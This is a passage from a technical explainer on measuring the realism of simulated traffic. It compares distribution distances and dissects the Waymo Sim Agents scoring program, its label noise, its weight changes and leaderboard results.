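W = ∫ |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)| dx = 0.05 × 1 second = 0.05 seconds

If the missing 5 per cent had gone to the 2.5-second bin, total variation would still be 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.10 seconds. The other measures described so far treat bins as unrelated labels, so they reach their maximum as soon as two distributions stop overlapping, whether they are 1 second apart or 10. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) reports the Wasserstein distance alongside the Kullback-Leibler divergence for this reason. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*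 (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for acceleration and jerk, together with a best-of-many path error and a collision rate.

The distance is conveniently in the units of the feature, but equal changes in headway don't mean equal changes in danger. Moving 5 per cent of cars from a headway of 0.5 seconds to 1.5 seconds adds exactly as much to the distance as moving them from 8.5 to 9.5. Comparing reciprocals of headway would give short headways more weight.

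**Maximum mean discrepancy** needs no bins. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a similarity that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent recorded values, y and y′ are independent simulated ones, and E is the average. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), in which σ sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. With σ = 1 second, the example gives an MMD of 0.044. MMD works for several features at once if they are first put on comparable scales, and *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) applies it to features learned by a neural network. An MMD value means little by itself because it depends on σ. The same two distributions are 0.071 apart with σ = 0.1 seconds and 0.005 apart with σ = 10 seconds.

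### A missing dangerous bin

Now suppose that 0.1 per cent of real headways are only about 0.1 seconds, and that we move them from the first bin into their own. Splitting the bin changes almost nothing if the simulator produces these headways equally often. If it never produces them, and those cars keep headways of 1.5 seconds instead, the distances change as follows.

| Measure | Original example | Dangerous headways missing |
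|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Hellinger | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| Kullback-Leibler, real to simulated | 0.021 nats | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler, simulated to real | 0.017 nats | 0.019 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Wasserstein | 0.050 s | 0.051 s |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (σ = 1 s) | 0.044 | 0.045 |

This hardly matters for a test of ordinary motorway driving, and the small changes are about right. But the simulator may have lost most of the cases that lead to crashes, which matters for estimating a crash rate, and only one of the seven figures shows any sign of this.

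Even that warning usually disappears, because analysts avoid infinities by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the count in every bin. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* adds 0.1 to each simulated count before calculating Jensen-Shannon divergence. Doing the same for Kullback-Leibler with 10,000 simulated headways would turn the infinite value into 0.025 nats, and adding 1 would give 0.023. Both are so close to the original 0.021 that nobody would investigate. It is better to list the empty bins separately than to smooth them.

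The same paper also warns against scoring simulated values by how common they are in the recordings, because a simulator with no variety can then score better than one that matches the recordings exactly. In its example, the recorded distribution for vehicles entering a scene has shares of 0.6852, 0.2280, 0.0623, 0.0175 and 0.0069 in five bins. A simulator that always lands in the first bin gets a penalty of −ln 0.6852 = 0.378. One that reproduces all five shares exactly gets an average penalty of 0.874, because the rare cases it correctly includes receive larger penalties. (The paper prints 0.993, but its own shares give 0.874.)

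Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks the two simulators correctly, giving 0 to the exact match and 0.124 to the one with no variety. But when the divergence is rescaled as 1 − JS/ln 2, the simulator with no variety still scores 0.82 out of 1, which many readers would take for a good result. The Waymo benchmark's likelihood score doesn't have this fault because it works in the opposite direction, scoring recorded values against the simulated distribution.

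### Bin width and sample size

Wide bins can hide an error completely. If the first two headway bins are merged, the shares become 0.70 and 0.30 in both real and simulated traffic, and every distance calculated from the histogram is zero, even though the simulation is still missing short headways.

Narrow bins have the opposite effect, because chance differences add up across bins. For two independent samples of n values from the same distribution, spread evenly over K bins, total variation averages about √((K − 1)/(πn)). With 1,000 values in each sample, a perfect simulator would score about 0.025 with 3 bins and 0.125 with 50. In the headway example, with 200 values in each sample, chance alone would produce a total variation of about 0.05, as large as the error itself. The real-to-real baseline described earlier measures this noise directly if it uses the same bins and sample sizes.

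Traffic samples are also smaller than they look. One car recorded ten times a second for 13 seconds supplies 130 headways, but these are nearly identical, so the number of separate cars is a safer guide to the sample size.

Rare bins need the largest samples. If a bin holds 0.1 per cent of cases, a sample of 1,000 independent values will leave it empty 37 per cent of the time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for a perfect simulator would then be infinite in more than a third of tests. Reducing that risk to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 values.

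Wasserstein distance doesn't need bins. With equal numbers of recorded and simulated values, one can sort both lists, pair the values in order, and average the absolute differences. Sampling noise remains, and a few extreme values can dominate the average, so outliers caused by tracking errors have to be removed first. Maximum mean discrepancy doesn't need bins either, but its kernel width, σ, affects the result much as bin width would. If σ is too large, differences are hidden, and if it is too small, almost no two values count as similar.

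Because the measures respond differently, a simulator can improve on one and not on another. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) reviews ten such measures and gives examples in which the speed of convergence depends on the measure. It is sensible to fix the measure, the bins and the sample size before seeing any results.

### Right features in the wrong combinations

Comparing each feature separately can miss a serious fault. Suppose half the recorded cars drive at 10 metres per second and half at 30, and half the gaps are 15 metres and half 45. Real drivers mostly leave long gaps at high speed, but a simulator that gave the fast cars the short gaps would still match the recorded distributions of speed and gap.

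| Combination | Headway | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, short gap | 1.5 s | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow, long gap | 4.5 s | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fast, short gap | 0.5 s | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fast, long gap | 1.5 s | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The simulated speeds have the same distribution as the recorded speeds, and so do the simulated and recorded gaps, so every distance computed on either feature alone is zero. But fast cars with short gaps are five times as common in the simulation as in the recordings, and the total variation distance between the joint distributions of speed and gap is 0.4.

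The direct solution is to bin the features jointly, but the number of cells grows quickly. Five features with ten bins each make 100,000 cells, and most will be empty in any dataset. An option that needs less data is to include features that already combine others. Headway is gap divided by speed, and comparing headways reveals the fault here, because the share at 0.5 seconds is 0.05 in real traffic and 0.25 in simulation. Time to collision similarly combines gap and closing speed. Another option is to compare gaps separately within each speed range, which needs more data than a single comparison but much less than filling 100,000 cells would.

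### The Michigan simulator of 2021

The motorway simulator by Yan and colleagues was an early attempt to build traffic around these distances. For each combination of speed, gap and closing speed, they counted how often drivers in the Michigan recordings chose each acceleration. Simulated drivers then drew their accelerations from those frequencies. They handled lane changes similarly. They ran 100 simulations of a three-lane motorway, each with ten minutes of warm-up and five of measurement, and calculated Hellinger distances between the simulated and recorded driving. They also tested SUMO with two car-following rules fitted to the Michigan data.

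| Simulator | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO with the Intelligent Driver Model | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO with the Wiedemann 99 rule | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Drawing from recorded actions | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| The same, after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |

Drawing from recorded actions (third row) gave the least realistic speeds of the four, though each single action was about as realistic as the data allowed. Yan and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the simulation runs. An average acceleration that is too high by 0.01 metres per second squared would not be visible in a histogram of accelerations, but if nothing counteracts it, it adds 6 metres per second in ten minutes. Realism therefore has to be measured after the traffic has run for as long as it will in the tests.

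Their correction treats a car's speed as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Such a chain settles into a stable long-run distribution, and they looked for the smallest change to the action frequencies that would make this distribution equal the recorded one. By the bounds given earlier, the resulting Hellinger distance of 0.147 means that between 2 and 21 per cent of the simulated speeds are in the wrong bin, compared with at least 57 per cent for SUMO with the Intelligent Driver Model. Because the correction was fitted to the recorded speeds, the 0.147 measures how well the fit held up over 15 minutes and is weaker evidence about other traffic. The gaps started much closer to the recorded ones and improved less.

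The lane-change figures given earlier (one every 4.86 kilometres in simulation, one every 4.45 in real traffic) are a more independent check, because the correction did not adjust lane changes and the real figure came from a separate study published in 2004. But the figures only compare how often lane changes happen. Every simulated lane change took exactly 1 second at constant speed, so a cut-in in this simulator is much more abrupt than most real ones.

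Yan and colleagues ran a simple automated vehicle through 5 million 400-metre drives in each of two simulators, their own and SUMO. It crashed 276 times in theirs and never in SUMO. Zero is clearly not a useful estimate, but the distances between simulated and recorded speeds and gaps can't show whether 276 is right.

### REARL and current practice

Hellinger distance is still in use, for example in *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with accumulating errors by correcting the traffic while the simulation runs. It compares the last five seconds of simulated speeds and the current average distance between vehicles with the most similar of 15 typical scenes from highD. If either difference exceeds a threshold, a language model chooses the simulated drivers' next actions, using the real scene as a guide. The tests used ten vehicles on a four-lane motorway for 60 seconds, and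 50 highD scenes that had not been used to set the thresholds.

The table shows the main results. CRITICAL is an earlier method that uses a language model only to set up the starting conditions. The last row is a rough calculation, explained below, from highD's published totals.

| Traffic | Speed (Hellinger) | Spacing error | Mean headway | Lane changes per vehicle per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
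| Rule-based drivers | 0.346 | 0.90 | 7.7 s | 0.008 |
| CRITICAL | 0.328 | 2.05 | 7.2 s | 0.563 |
| REARL, default language model | 0.307 | 0.84 | 22.9 s | 0.071 |
| REARL with DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.256 | 0.86 | 16.3 s | 0.062 |
| highD, rough calculation | – | – | 2 to 3 s | 0.004 to 0.006 |

REARL does best on the two features that the program monitors, though with a different language model on each. The differences in speed are hard to interpret because each Hellinger distance compares two five-second windows of ten vehicles, with speeds in eight bins. A car's speed changes little in five seconds, so a window contains not many more than ten independent values. Two samples of ten from the same distribution, spread evenly over four bins, would be about 0.3 apart by chance, and two samples of fifty would be about 0.11 apart. Much of every figure in the column may therefore be noise, and pooling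 the windows before calculating the distance would have removed most of it. REARL's own result varied from 0.297 to 0.347 across 16 combinations of thresholds, a range slightly wider than its lead over the rule-based drivers.

The highD reference is also less direct than it seems, because Bi and colleagues rescaled its speeds to fit a range of 5 to 32 metres per second. Their formula for the spacing error, as printed, divides by the simulated spacing, while the usual version divides by the real one. CRITICAL's error of 2.05 means that simulated vehicles are at about a third of the real spacing under the printed formula, but about three times the real spacing under the usual one.

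The paper gives no real-traffic values for headway or lane changes. It treats longer headways as more conservative and REARL's lane-change rate as a natural middle course, but highD's totals suggest that the longest headways are unrealistic. Its drones filmed about 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours on roads with two or three lanes each way, which is between 1,100 and 1,700 vehicles per lane per hour, or one every 2 to 3 seconds. The definitions differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a mean headway of 22.9 seconds, which at 25 metres per second is a gap of more than 500 metres.

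For lane changes, the earlier highD estimates of one every 5 to 8 kilometres equal 0.004 to 0.006 per vehicle per second at the speeds recorded there. The rule-based drivers come closest, at 0.008, a rate the paper calls "overly passive". REARL's default version changes lanes about once every 14 seconds per car, more than ten times as often as real traffic. Bi and colleagues caution that their results are not a general validation of realism. A column of recorded values would have shown why, because the corrections brought the two monitored features slightly closer to the recordings while headways and lane changes moved further away.

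## Computing the Waymo Sim Agents realism score

WOSAC, the Waymo benchmark, scores each scene separately, whereas the distances described so far compare a pool of simulated values with a pool of recorded ones. For each scene, the scoring program estimates how much probability the simulator gave to what actually happened next. It then averages these estimates to get the realism meta-metric, where higher is better.

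### Thirty-two futures for each scene

Each scene comes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and has ten readings a second. Entrants receive the map, the traffic lights and the first 11 readings, which cover one second of movement up to the present. They simulate the next eight seconds (80 readings) 32 times. They must move every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128 including the ego vehicle, and upload a position and heading for each at every step. Waymo keeps the real futures of its 44,920 test scenes secret. Montali and colleagues scored 44,520 of these scenes and left out the rest, mostly because the number of road users differed between two versions of the data.

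The task leaves out road users who come into view after the start, and everyone else stays the same size throughout.

Waymo also sets two rules for producing the rollouts. The simulation must advance step by step, with each movement depending on what has happened so far. The model that drives the ego vehicle must be separate from the one that controls the other road users, so that a developer could later swap in new driving software. Both rules are hard to enforce because entrants run their own simulators and upload only the results. In the 2024 edition of *Sim Agents*, the official rules page, Waymo said it would check compliance manually by reading code and papers and talking to the entrants.

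The step-by-step rule greatly affects the score. When Montali and colleagues made a prediction model replan ten times a second instead of twice, its score fell from 0.472 to 0.365. Such models learn only from recordings, and replanning more often gives their small errors more chances to build up. The 2023 rules required a new step ten times a second. By 2024, Waymo accepted one model run per second, with interpolated positions in between.

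In principle, the score should be the probability of the whole recorded future. Montali and colleagues give two reasons for not computing it: many simulators can generate traffic but can't calculate its probability, and a future with dozens of road users and 80 steps has far too many dimensions for its probability to be estimated from 32 samples. They instead reduce each future to a few features and estimate the probabilities of those features from histograms of the rollouts.

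### Features and weights

The current version of the realism score has ten features, defined in the current edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents*. Waymo keeps their weights in a configuration file. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) restates the weights and gives the score on each feature for the paper's own simulator, SMART-R1.

| Feature | What the program measures | Weight | SMART-R1 |
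|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | distance moved in each step | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | change in speed between steps | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | change in heading in each step | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | change in turning speed | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Collision | whether the agent hits anything during the rollout | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Distance to nearest road user | metres, negative if the two overlap | 0.10 | 0.392 |
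| Time to collision | seconds until impact at constant speed, vehicles only | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Leaving the road | whether the agent leaves the drivable area during the rollout | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Distance to road edge | metres, negative inside the road | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Red-light violation | whether a vehicle passes a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |

The meta-metric is the weighted average of these scores. Multiplying each SMART-R1 score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.7858, which matches the total that Pei and colleagues report. The weights they list must therefore be very close to the ones Waymo used. The scores for collisions and leaving the road contribute 0.48 of that total, and the four motion features together contribute 0.10.

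Montali and colleagues define time to collision more narrowly than the general definition does. They calculate it only when one road user is following another, which they judge by how well the two line up in heading and sideways position, so a car about to be hit from the side has no time-to-collision value.

### Scoring a collision and a braking car

Collisions are the simplest case. Suppose the recorded car doesn't collide, but its simulated counterpart does in 2 of the 32 rollouts. The simulator gave the recorded outcome a probability of 30/32, so the car's collision likelihood is 0.94. If the recorded car had collided, the likelihood would have been 2/32, or 0.06. A rollout with several collisions counts the same as a rollout with one.

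Montali and colleagues smooth the counts by adding 0.1 to every bin, which changes these values slightly. With one bin for "collision" and one for "no collision", 30/32 becomes 30.1/32.2, or 0.935. If every agent in every scene had two false collisions like this, the meta-metric would be about 0.016 lower than with none.

Speed takes more work to score because it has a value at every step. Suppose the recorded car brakes for a red light. The program sorts the car's 80 recorded speeds into bins and does the same with the 2,560 speeds from the rollouts (32 rollouts of 80 steps each). The bins here are chosen for the example.

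| Speed (metres per second) | Recorded | Simulated | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 40 | 1,536 | 0.60 |
| 5 to 10 | 20 | 640 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 5 | 20 | 384 | 0.15 |

Each recorded speed receives the simulated share of its bin as its likelihood. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and then converts back, which amounts to a geometric mean. Half of the recorded speeds are in the first bin and a quarter in each of the others, so the result is

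0.60^0.5 × 0.25^0.25 × 0.15^0.25 ≈ 0.34

Cornelisse describes this step as an ordinary average, which would give 0.40. The difference becomes much larger when the rollouts miss something the real car did. If no simulated car had slowed below 5 metres per second, and those 384 speeds had fallen in the middle bin instead, the bin for speeds below 5 metres per second would hold only its smoothing count of 0.1. The geometric mean would then drop to 0.05, while the ordinary average would stay at 0.40. To score well, a simulator therefore needs at least a few rollouts in which the car does what the real one did.

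The program repeats this for each agent and each feature. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, the page for a related challenge, Sim Agents builds and scores the distributions separately for each agent. The program averages the results over agents, then over scenes, to get the ten scores that go into the weighted total.

### Pooling over time and a missing minus sign

Published descriptions differ on whether the program pools speeds over time, as in the example above. Waymo writes that the program builds a histogram "at each step for each object", which would mean 80 histograms of 32 speeds each. Cornelisse describes a single histogram of all 2,560 speeds.

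The published scores are evidence that the metric pools time steps into one histogram. Montali and colleagues scored 32 identical copies of the recorded paths as if they were simulated rollouts. If each step had its own histogram, all 32 speeds would fall in the same bin as the recorded speed and the likelihood would be nearly 1, but the reported speed score is 0.561. They explain that pooling lets a simulated car brake a little earlier or later than the real one without losing credit.

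PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* documents an independent, faster re-implementation that keeps the original logic and weighting. PufferDrive's code also uses pooling by default because, according to a note in the code, copies would score close to 1 without it.

The other puzzle is a formula. One version of the paper by Montali and colleagues defines the score for a feature as

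m = exp(average of NLLₜ)

where NLLₜ is the negative logarithm of the likelihood at step t. As printed, this formula gives a value of at least 1 and rises as the match gets worse. The braking car would score 2.93. The version from December 2023 has the missing minus sign, exp(−average of NLLₜ), which gives 0.34. Since every published feature score is between 0 and 1, the mistake was evidently in the text and not in the program.

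The formula for the total has a similar slip, which remains in the later version. It divides the weighted sum by the number of features, even though the weights already add up to 1. Applied as written, the formula would have limited every 2023 score to about 0.11.

### Why a perfect copy scores below 1

Pooling also explains why replayed recordings don't get full marks. Suppose all 32 rollouts copy the braking car exactly. The simulated shares are then 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the score is

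0.50^0.5 × 0.25^0.25 × 0.25^0.25 ≈ 0.35

The copy loses points because the car's speed varied, so the speed values fall in more than one bin. If the car had stayed in one speed bin for the eight seconds, its copy would score almost exactly 1. Collisions and leaving the road each have one outcome per rollout, so copies score 1.000 on both.

No simulated histogram can score higher on a pooled feature than a copy of the recording, because the average logarithm of the simulated shares is highest when they equal the recorded shares. Montali and colleagues therefore treat the score of replayed recordings as a practical upper limit. Copying the recording requires information about the future that a simulator doesn't have, so even a perfectly realistic simulator would usually score lower.

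Suppose half of all drivers in this situation brake as above and the other half continue at a steady 12 metres per second. A perfect simulator produces 16 rollouts of each kind, so its shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. If the recorded driver continued, the perfect simulator scores 0.75 and a copy scores 1. If the recorded driver braked, the perfect simulator scores 0.31 and the copy scores 0.35. The gap between their scores over the whole test set depends on how unpredictable real drivers are, which nobody knows.

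### The 2023 results

The first challenge ran from 16 March to 23 May 2023 and drew 24 test submissions and 16 validation submissions from ten teams. Waymo later found that its program had checked collisions and road departures inaccurately. The original leaderboard remains in Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* and still determines the official 2023 result. Montali and colleagues later published corrected scores.

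| Simulator | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | 0.238 | 0.287 |
| Winner (MVTE) | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| Recorded paths replayed | 0.765 | 0.722 |

The random agent puts every road user at a random point near the ego vehicle at each step, so they overlap constantly and its corrected collision score is 0.000. The constant-velocity agent continues in a straight line at the last recorded speed. MVTE picks one of three neural network variants for each rollout to make the rollouts more varied. Its team was the only one that had trained its model on its own simulated traffic as well as on recordings.

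The random agent scores 0.734 for time to collision, not far below the 0.881 for replayed recordings, but it scores 0.000 for distance to the nearest road user, where the recordings score 0.485. MVTE was already very close to the recordings in turning acceleration (0.481 against 0.489) but well behind in collisions (0.893 against 1.000).

The correction changed the scores more than most modelling improvements have since. One prediction model that repeated its most likely path went from 0.425 to 0.575 on the test scenes with no change to its traffic. Its collision score went from 0.342 on the validation scenes under the old program to 0.870 on the test scenes under the new one. The scenes differ, but the replayed recordings got nearly the same total on both sets under the old program (0.766 and 0.765), so most of the increase probably comes from the correction.

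Replayed recordings, by contrast, scored lower after the correction, and one feature accounts for the entire drop. Their score for distance to the nearest road user was 0.973 on the validation scenes before the correction and 0.485 on the test scenes after it. The earlier value is what 32 identical copies would get from a smoothed ten-bin histogram at each step (32.1/33). The program may therefore have scored this one feature step by step at first and pooled the steps later, but this is only an inference from the numbers.

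### Why scores from different years don't compare

Waymo has changed the scoring several times since then, but past leaderboards keep their old scores. The March 2024 update made four changes:

- The program began to smooth its estimates of speed and acceleration.
- For collisions, it began to treat road users as capsules instead of rectangles. A capsule has rounded ends. On a car 2 metres wide, fully rounded ends would remove up to 40 centimetres at each corner, so two cars whose labelled corners just overlap would no longer collide.
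- It became better at detecting when a vehicle leaves the road near an overpass, where one road runs above another.
- Waymo recalibrated the histogram bins, which can change the score on a feature even when the traffic is the same. In the braking example, a single bin from 0 to 15 metres per second would raise the simulator's score from 0.34 to 1.

The 2025 version added red-light violations and limited time to collision to vehicles, so pedestrians and cyclists no longer affect that feature.

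The weights also changed, which by itself makes newer scores look better. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature. In 2025, they each count five times as much as speed or acceleration. The corrected 2023 totals fit weights of 0.18 for those two features and 0.09 for the other seven, which means a perfect result on every feature would have scored 0.99. Applying the 2025 weights, scaled up to make up for the missing red-light feature, to MVTE's corrected feature scores raises its total from 0.645 to 0.725. The simulated traffic is the same, but this increase is more than half of the apparent progress from MVTE to SMART-R1's 0.786.

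The red-light feature also raises scores a little. SMART-R1 gets 0.982 on it, well above its average on the other features. If the feature were removed and the other weights scaled up in proportion, SMART-R1's total would be about 0.776 instead of 0.786. A fair comparison between years therefore requires scoring the old simulator's rollouts with the new program. Pei and colleagues did this for SMART, the 2024 model that SMART-R1 is based on.

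### Leaderboard standings

Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but its leaderboards "remain fully active", according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Anyone can submit test results up to three times in 30 days. Pei and colleagues published these standings for the 2025 version of the score. SMART-R1 ranked first when they submitted it, but newer entries may have overtaken it.

| Simulator | Total | Motion | Interaction | Map |
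|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| CLSFT | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7844 | 0.4893 | 0.8128 | 0.9164 |
| comBOT | 0.7837 | 0.4899 | 0.8102 | 0.9175 |
| UniMM | 0.7829 | 0.4914 | 0.8089 | 0.9161 |
| SimFormer | 0.7820 | 0.4920 | 0.8060 | 0.9167 |
| SMART (re-run) | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |

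The scores of these eight simulators differ by at most 0.0044. At least four of the simulators are SMART or build on it. CLSFT is SMART with further training on its own rollouts, comBOT combines CLSFT with another model, and SMART-R1 adds a training stage that uses the meta-metric itself as the reward. This shared base leads to similar traffic and similar scores. SMART-R1 scores highest on motion features, RLFTSim on interaction features, and TrajTok on map features.

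The gap of 0.0006 between first and second place reflects a very small difference in behaviour. One extra false collision among an agent's 32 rollouts lowers that agent's weighted score by about 0.008, so SMART-R1 would lose its lead if roughly one agent in 13 had one more false collision.

The leaderboard extends well below these eight. When Cornelisse checked it, a score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th of 36. Researchers still use the protocol for simulators with goals other than the top score. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested sim agents that a user can make faster or more cautious, and accepted a lower rank than the best imitation models in return for that control.

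PufferDrive's tests give a rough estimate of how much scores can still improve. On its larger validation set, replayed recordings score 0.833, CLSFT scores 0.795 and a random policy scores 0.497. These totals appear to use the nine older features, without the red-light feature, and PufferDrive selected the scenes itself, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. But they suggest that CLSFT has closed almost nine tenths of the gap between random driving and an exact copy of the recordings. The remaining 0.038 is an upper limit on further progress, because part of it comes from knowing what each driver went on to do.

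## Where the Waymo score misleads

A simulator's realism score can rise because its traffic becomes more realistic or because of a quirk in the scoring program or the recordings. Cornelisse tested for such quirks by keeping the driving fixed and changing only the collision and off-road flags the program assigned to it. The tests used PufferDrive's version of the score and began with scenes whose recordings contained no labelled collisions or road departures. In these scenes, 32 copies of the human drivers' paths scored 0.820, and agents moving at random scored 0.454.

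### Adding collisions by hand

Cornelisse first added collision flags by hand to the copied human paths. Flagging one moment in each of the 32 rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but flagging every moment of just one rollout barely changed it.

Both results follow from the scoring procedure, which counts a rollout with many collisions the same as a rollout with one. If all 32 rollouts contain a collision but the recording doesn't, the collision likelihood falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the total score falls by about 0.25, the feature's weight. If only one rollout contains a collision, the likelihood is still about 31/32 and the total falls by less than 0.01.

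The large drop seems fair, and perhaps even lenient. A simulator in which a careful driver crashes in every rollout is useless for most purposes, yet it still scores well above random movement. Counting each rollout once is also easier to defend than the test suggests, because cars that crash usually stay in contact, and counting every tenth of a second would turn one crash into dozens. The main flaw is that the score ignores severity, so a scrape at walking pace lowers it as much as a high-speed crash does.

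### Human paths without the errors

The second test used 5,000 random scenes from the training set, without any cleaning. Cornelisse again copied the human paths exactly but set every collision and off-road flag to "no". The simulated driver made no mistakes according to the flags, but it scored only 0.72.

This loss is about twice what it would be if the program took a plain average over road users. Collision flags appear on 4.2 per cent of paths and off-road flags on 16.3 per cent, so with a plain average, missing all of them would lower the score by about 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163), or 0.05. Copies that keep their flags score about 0.83 on similar data, so the actual loss is about 0.1.

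The likely reason is how the program combines likelihoods across road users. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as a geometric mean over both road users and time steps. Suppose a scene has five road users, and the recording wrongly shows one leaving the road. A simulator that keeps all five on the road gets an off-road likelihood of about 0.003 for that one and almost 1 for the others. The plain average would be 0.80, but the geometric mean is 0.31. The bad label therefore lowers the scene's total score by 0.17 instead of 0.05.

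Some of the lost score may be deserved, because some off-road flags are correct. The rest is a penalty for staying on the road when the human driver did too.

### A recorded car that seemed to hit the road edge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, found a scene where this happened to working simulators. Measurement noise made the recorded car appear to touch the road boundary. Their basic model, trained only to imitate recordings, left the road in 6.7 per cent of cases. They also made two safer versions, one by reinforcement learning (rewarding good rollouts) and one by generating extra rollouts and keeping the safest. Both left the road in only 0.5 per cent of cases but scored far lower, at 0.550 and 0.548 against 0.700 for the basic model.

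The off-road feature explains the entire difference. Its likelihood fell from 0.771 to 0.176, which lowers the overall score by 0.149 because the feature has a weight of one quarter. Wang and colleagues checked the validation set by hand and estimated that about 6 per cent of scenes have this problem. If each of those scenes lowered a safer simulator's score by 0.15, its average would fall by 0.009, twice the gap between first and eighth place in the standings above.

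Safer driving still usually raises the score. Across a sample of validation scenes, keeping the safest rollouts cut the off-road rate from 15.3 to 5.2 per cent and raised the score from 0.724 to 0.758. The false road-edge contacts reduce the score gain from staying on the road but don't turn it into a loss. Most of these tests used the 2024 scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues expected Waymo to address the problem in 2025. Road departures still account for a quarter of the total weight in the 2025 rules.

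### Reactions at the wrong moment

Pooling values over time creates a different problem. Suppose a car cuts in after 2 seconds, and the recorded driver behind it brakes for a second and then speeds up again. A simulated driver who does the same thing four seconds later produces the same speeds and accelerations, so it scores the same on both features as one who reacts on time. The distance features would reflect some of the shrinking gap to the car ahead, but the program pools those over time too.

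Label errors make this worse. Cornelisse points out that if the recording contains one false collision early on, an agent that collides at every step scores higher than one that never collides.

Ahmadi and colleagues defend the pooling as a deliberate simplification, arguing that scoring each moment separately would reward strict imitation of one recorded driver. That argument justifies some tolerance in timing, but not treating all moments in the eight seconds as interchangeable.

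### A higher score with more collisions

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the score doesn't measure safety. It compares three models. The first was trained by self-play, in which agents learn by trial and error among copies of themselves. They earned a point for reaching a destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The second, trained by regularised self-play, also incurred a penalty for departing from a small model that had been trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The third was CLSFT, the imitation model built on SMART, which was trained on the whole Waymo training set.

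| Simulated drivers | Realism score | Collisions among their own copies | Collisions with replayed traffic | Of these, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (CLSFT) | 0.755 | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Regularised self-play | 0.725 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The collision rates come from 10,000 scenes that none of the models had trained on. The last two columns cover tests where the model drove only the ego vehicle, and the "at fault" figures are shares of all scenes. The imitation model scored highest on realism, but it collided twice as often as regularised self-play in replayed traffic and about 30 times as often when driving among copies of itself.

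The self-play agents' lower scores still reflected a real difference from human driving, because the agents reached their destinations too quickly. Each was given the recorded driver's final position as its destination, which should have helped it resemble that driver. Agents trained by self-play alone finished in 38 steps on average, in scenes that last 90. They were typically 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human along the road, but only 2.4 metres off to the side. Agents trained with regularisation took 64 steps, and the two errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. A developer who needs traffic at a human pace has good reason to prefer the higher-scoring models.

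The collision columns matter more to a developer whose tests are spoiled by false crashes. On collisions, none of the three is close to human. In nine-second scenes, an at-fault rate of 0.7 per cent means one crash every 21 minutes of driving, and 1.6 per cent means one every 9 minutes. Some of these crashes may happen because the replayed cars don't react.

The study also found a large difference in collision severity, which the realism score doesn't measure because it records only whether a collision occurs. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in speed at each at-fault impact. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely, in 23.3 per cent of impacts for self-play alone and 2.0 per cent for regularised self-play.

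### Training directly on the score

RLFTSim, like SMART-R1, starts from SMART and uses the realism score as a reward. For SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues generate complete rollouts, score them with the official program and subtract 0.77, roughly the model's existing score. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored above that level. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and a final round of imitation brings it back towards the recordings.

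This raised the test score from 0.7846, for a version with imitation training only, to 0.7858. The off-road feature, which has the noisiest labels, rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554 and accounted for about three fifths of the gain. Collisions accounted for about a seventh, while the scores for speed and for distance to the nearest road user fell very slightly. The higher off-road score could mean that the simulated cars stay on the road more reliably, or that they have become better at leaving it where the recorded car appears to.

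RLFTSim gives each rollout its own reward. It scores a group of rollouts, then scores the group again with each one left out. If removing a rollout lowers the score, the model learns to produce more like it. Ahmadi and colleagues report a rise from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the test set. On the leaderboard's own scale, this result is practically level with SMART-R1's. The reported figure looks higher because their table gives every model the full score for obeying red lights, which adds about 0.001.

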